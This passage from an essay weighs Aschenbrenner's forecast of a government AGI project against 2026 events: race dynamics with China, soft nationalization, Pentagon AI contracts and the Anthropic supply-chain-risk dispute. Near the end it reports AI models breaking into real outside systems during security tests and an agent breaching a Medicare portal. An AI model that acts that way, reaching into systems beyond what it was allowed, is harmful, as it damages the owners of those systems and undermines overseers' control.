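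Harris and Harris see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is little reason to race against it. The project might be secret, but everyone they consulted agreed that its energy use would reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but then the race is close and the United States has no comfortable lead that would let it slow down for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a race important enough to justify The Project and a lead large enough to allow a pause. He does recognize the danger of an attack. When Patel asked why China wouldn't blow up a data center in Arizona, he said the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation.

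Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. The remedy for a trust dilemma is a way to verify that neither side is cheating. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful if the same companies are building both, possibly in the same data centers. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and that chips capable of verifying an agreement are years away.

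A lot therefore depends on whether China is already racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn the United States against provoking it. Harris and Harris say the race has already begun. They cite a Chinese plan to invest one trillion yuan (about $137 billion at market exchange rates) in AI infrastructure, and reports that the AI company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. This is good evidence that China wants a strong AI industry and guards its secrets, but weaker evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, because a country that only wanted to sell AI and modernize its factories might do the same.

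The EA Forum essay claims that Aschenbrenner's writing itself helps to create the race. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to treat issues such as nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer as threats to all of humanity. Sears found that such attempts tended to fail when the great powers saw the issue as a matter of national survival instead. After the Second World War, for example, plans for international control of atomic energy gave way to the arms race. The attempt to treat the ozone hole as a threat to humanity was a partial success.

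The essay supports its charge with word counts. Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three describe the race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. These counts show what he emphasizes, but they're crude evidence, since a writer can discuss the loss of control over AI at length without using "humanity" or "existential".

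One commenter made a similar complaint, that Aschenbrenner seemed to be trying to make his forecast come true by publishing it. Another reader replied bluntly that Aschenbrenner's statements are empirical claims, and that anyone who thinks they are wrong should explain why. The reply is partly right, because if China would race anyway, a gentler essay wouldn't have prevented it. But a forecast can come true partly because powerful people believed it, so its accuracy wouldn't settle whether publishing it was wise.

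Sears's cases aren't conclusive either. Countries that already distrust each other are more likely to see a technology as a national threat and less likely to agree on controlling it, so their rivalry may cause both the threat framing and the failure to control the technology. A LessWrong reader also pointed out that the essay partly assumes its conclusion, because Sears's definition of failure includes not dealing with the threat. The essayist conceded that the wording was poor but defended the case studies.

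A different critic on LessWrong found it odd that Aschenbrenner imagines a government alert enough to see that superintelligence will decide who holds power, and quick enough to take over the labs, yet one that never realizes it could lose control of the system. Aschenbrenner's officials do agonize over ambiguous safety tests, and they might understand the danger but press on because they fear China more. However, understanding the danger would also give them a reason to seek a deal with Beijing, and Aschenbrenner gives that possibility too little attention.

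### Contracts without a merger

Forethought names defense contracting as one way for the government to be closely involved without creating a single project. Its main objection to a single project would be much weaker under this arrangement, because rival labs could still expose each other's misconduct and compete for customers. Patel's objection would still apply, since a president could misuse a system that a contractor supplied. China might also see several labs working for the Pentagon as a weapons program, so the risk of provoking a race would remain.

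Separate contractors would also keep racing each other, so the government would not get the pause that Aschenbrenner hopes a merger would bring. Forethought suggests a partial solution: requiring a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model. That body could make all the labs slow down together while leaving them separate.

Harris and Harris recommend a public-private partnership in which the labs build the systems while officials supervise them and oversee security, control and the chain of command. They prefer this to a government-run project because most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a fast-moving effort day to day. Investors would receive profits from models that the project could safely sell. But Harris and Harris also want to concentrate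 private investment in a single project, so contractors would still make profits but most of the competition between them would disappear.

Contracts could also lead to an effective merger without any change in ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might allow the president to direct scarce computing power to a government project, leaving too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. The other labs would then no longer be competitors at the frontier, even though their shareholders still owned them. She adds that the government's power to use the law this way is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

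## Is the government taking control in the way he predicted?

Soon after Situational Awareness came out, two AI governance researchers published a rival forecast on the EA Forum and LessWrong. They expected the government to gain control of the frontier labs through many separate measures, adding more as its security worries grew, while the companies stayed privately owned. They called this "soft nationalization" and thought full state ownership would come only as a last resort.

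The researchers doubted that Washington would create a single national project, partly because the companies are so large. In 2024 Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and AI was central to their long-term plans, so taking their labs away would hurt shareholders and provoke a huge legal and political fight. American politicians also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and officials could probably get what they wanted with less trouble. The argument about size applies more to Google than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which the government could take over without breaking up a larger company.

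They list thirteen groups of measures, most of which run from mild to drastic. For example, the government could ask labs to report large training runs, then require approval for each one, and eventually ban runs above a certain size. It could place advisers in a lab's management, then take seats on the board, then choose the executives. It could also start with one-off contracts, move on to a partnership like Skunk Works, and end by absorbing the labs into a federal agency.

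The researchers read Aschenbrenner as predicting that the government would nationalize all frontier research. They overlooked his passage about contractors and his use of Skunk Works as a model. They still disagree with him, because he expects the labs to merge quickly after a shock, whereas they expect the labs to stay separate while government control builds up over several years.

Their forecast has its own weakness, since almost any regulation seems to confirm it. An EA Forum reader pointed out that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalized, and the researchers agreed that the term doesn't fit the milder measures well. A fairer test is whether a measure gives officials a say in what a lab builds or who can use it.

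A LessWrong commenter thought that if officials came to believe superintelligence would define the future of civilization, they would find ways around the legal and economic obstacles, and the result would be nationalization or something very close to it. One of the researchers replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government mainly wants control over a few things, such as cybersecurity, weapons and China's access to the technology. He also expected officials to need three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers are, and to try smaller measures in the meantime. The commenter is probably right about a government that is frightened enough, but the distinction between owning and controlling AI explains why even that government might not buy the companies, though it might still want them to merge.

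In an appendix to its research note, Forethought argues that a merger is not inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two. The first lab to automate AI research might leave the others far behind, but the government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best. Officials can also get closely involved through defense contracts, without a merger. Compulsory sales would be drastic and would put valuable weights in more places where China could steal them. But Forethought only needs to show that a merger is avoidable, and it makes a good case.

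### The prediction so far

Aschenbrenner's deadline, the end of 2028, is still about two years away, but some of the steps leading up to it should be visible by now.

| What he expected | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading labs merge "voluntarily" | No merger |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No; private money pays for the data centers |
| Democratic allies join the effort | No coordinated coalition |
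| The core researchers move to a secure site | No joint team; the labs' models run on classified networks |
| The labs work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does | Partly; several have contracts, but these are a small part of their business |
| The government decides how the military uses AI | Mostly; Anthropic refused its terms |
| The government decides when to train the next model | No; pending bills would give it some power |

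*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an essay that compares his forecasts with events up to May 2026, finds that he predicted technology much better than politics. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or were on track, but there had been no merger, no coalition and no surge in funding from Congress. The essay treats its verdict on the political forecasts as provisional.

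Washington raised the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI sooner than Aschenbrenner expected. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, according to The Washington Times (2024), which is close to Aschenbrenner's contractor model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, condemned the proposal and called an AGI race "a suicide race". Congress hasn't created the program. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which Slashdot covered under the headline *Trump Launches Genesis Mission, a Manhattan Project-Level AI Push*. However, the mission uses AI to speed up scientific research and leaves the labs independent.

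So far, the labs haven't needed Congress to pay for their data centers. In November the economist Jason Furman described the construction as one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Private funding could still run short. Reuters reported that AI shares dropped sharply this fall, partly because investors worried about financing. A long slump might make the labs more interested in public money.

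### Many contractors, no merger

His forecast that AI labs would become defense contractors has come true on a small scale. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the military's classified networks.

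The Pentagon also wanted a model from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Customers often specify what they want, but this request gives the Pentagon some influence over development, because labs shape a model's behavior through training. That influence covers only the version the Pentagon is buying.

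In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

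Michael repeated the point in September, telling reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because the leading company can change every month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A buyer who thinks this way has a good reason to keep the labs separate. That reason would be weaker if one lab got far ahead and stayed there, which Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion might cause.

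The military also seems to have worse AI tools than its suppliers' ordinary customers, so the government is far from leading AI development. One official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was at first a willing contractor. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal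 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI would do for surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

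Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. As the California judge later observed, these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

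Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

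The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. Thayer (2026) makes a broader argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that the military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but it doesn't justify stopping contractors from using Claude in their civilian work.

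Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 the California judge ruled for the company, finding that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else.

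On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can pose such a risk without any bad motive. It reasoned that even if Anthropic can't tamper with an existing model, it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. The majority also thought the government had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

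The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings stand for now, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the broader law remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. The court's record of overturning rulings that favored the executive suggests it will probably agree to a rehearing, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

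Anthropic behaved only partly like a contractor. Any company can turn down a contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But Anthropic also set conditions on how its models could be used, while Boeing doesn't require the Air Force to avoid certain missions when it sells bombers. Anthropic's rivals were more accommodating. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, and the May agreements covered "lawful operational use", according to the German broadcaster DW. Most of the labs therefore fit Aschenbrenner's comparison fairly well.

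The government's behavior fits his forecast less well. He expected the state to bring the leading labs into a single effort, but it expelled one of them, and it could do so because others were selling similar models. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude. Hegseth didn't demand a say over Anthropic's next training run, and he didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have been the closest step to The Project. The government was still interested in Anthropic's best work, and in April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

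The dispute also showed that the government has more power over a lab than its modest spending suggests. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Government lawyers later conceded in the California case that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, which makes the threat much weaker than Hegseth announced. Still, if the September ruling survives, future defense secretaries can use the same threat in negotiations with any lab. That would be real evidence for soft nationalization, because this power goes beyond a customer's ordinary ability to take its business elsewhere.

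### The hacking incidents and Washington's response

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, and milder versions of them happened in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, though the prime minister called the direct effects minor.

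On September 14, President Trump was still calling the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax." But on September 29 he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and five days later he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the incidents helped change attitudes in Washington.

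Aschenbrenner compared the merger he predicted to the commitments the labs made to the White House in 2023. This time the labs have volunteered to hire auditors. Clayton's role fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that national security officials would take the lead. But Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", which suggests he isn't about to take over the industry.

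Some members of Congress want to go further. In early December the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of them is law. If one passed, officials would gain power over development itself, which the Pentagon's contracts mostly don't give them. They would use that power through a civilian regulator while the labs kept competing, much as the soft nationalization researchers expected. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, which would rule out The Project.

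The incidents so far may have been too mild to test Aschenbrenner's forecast. His model for the moment of alarm is Covid in March 2020, and these incidents were far less serious. A break-in during a botched security test is much easier to treat as a problem for auditors than a crisis on that scale. An attack that shut down a power grid, or proof that China had stolen a leading model, would put far more pressure on the government to take control.
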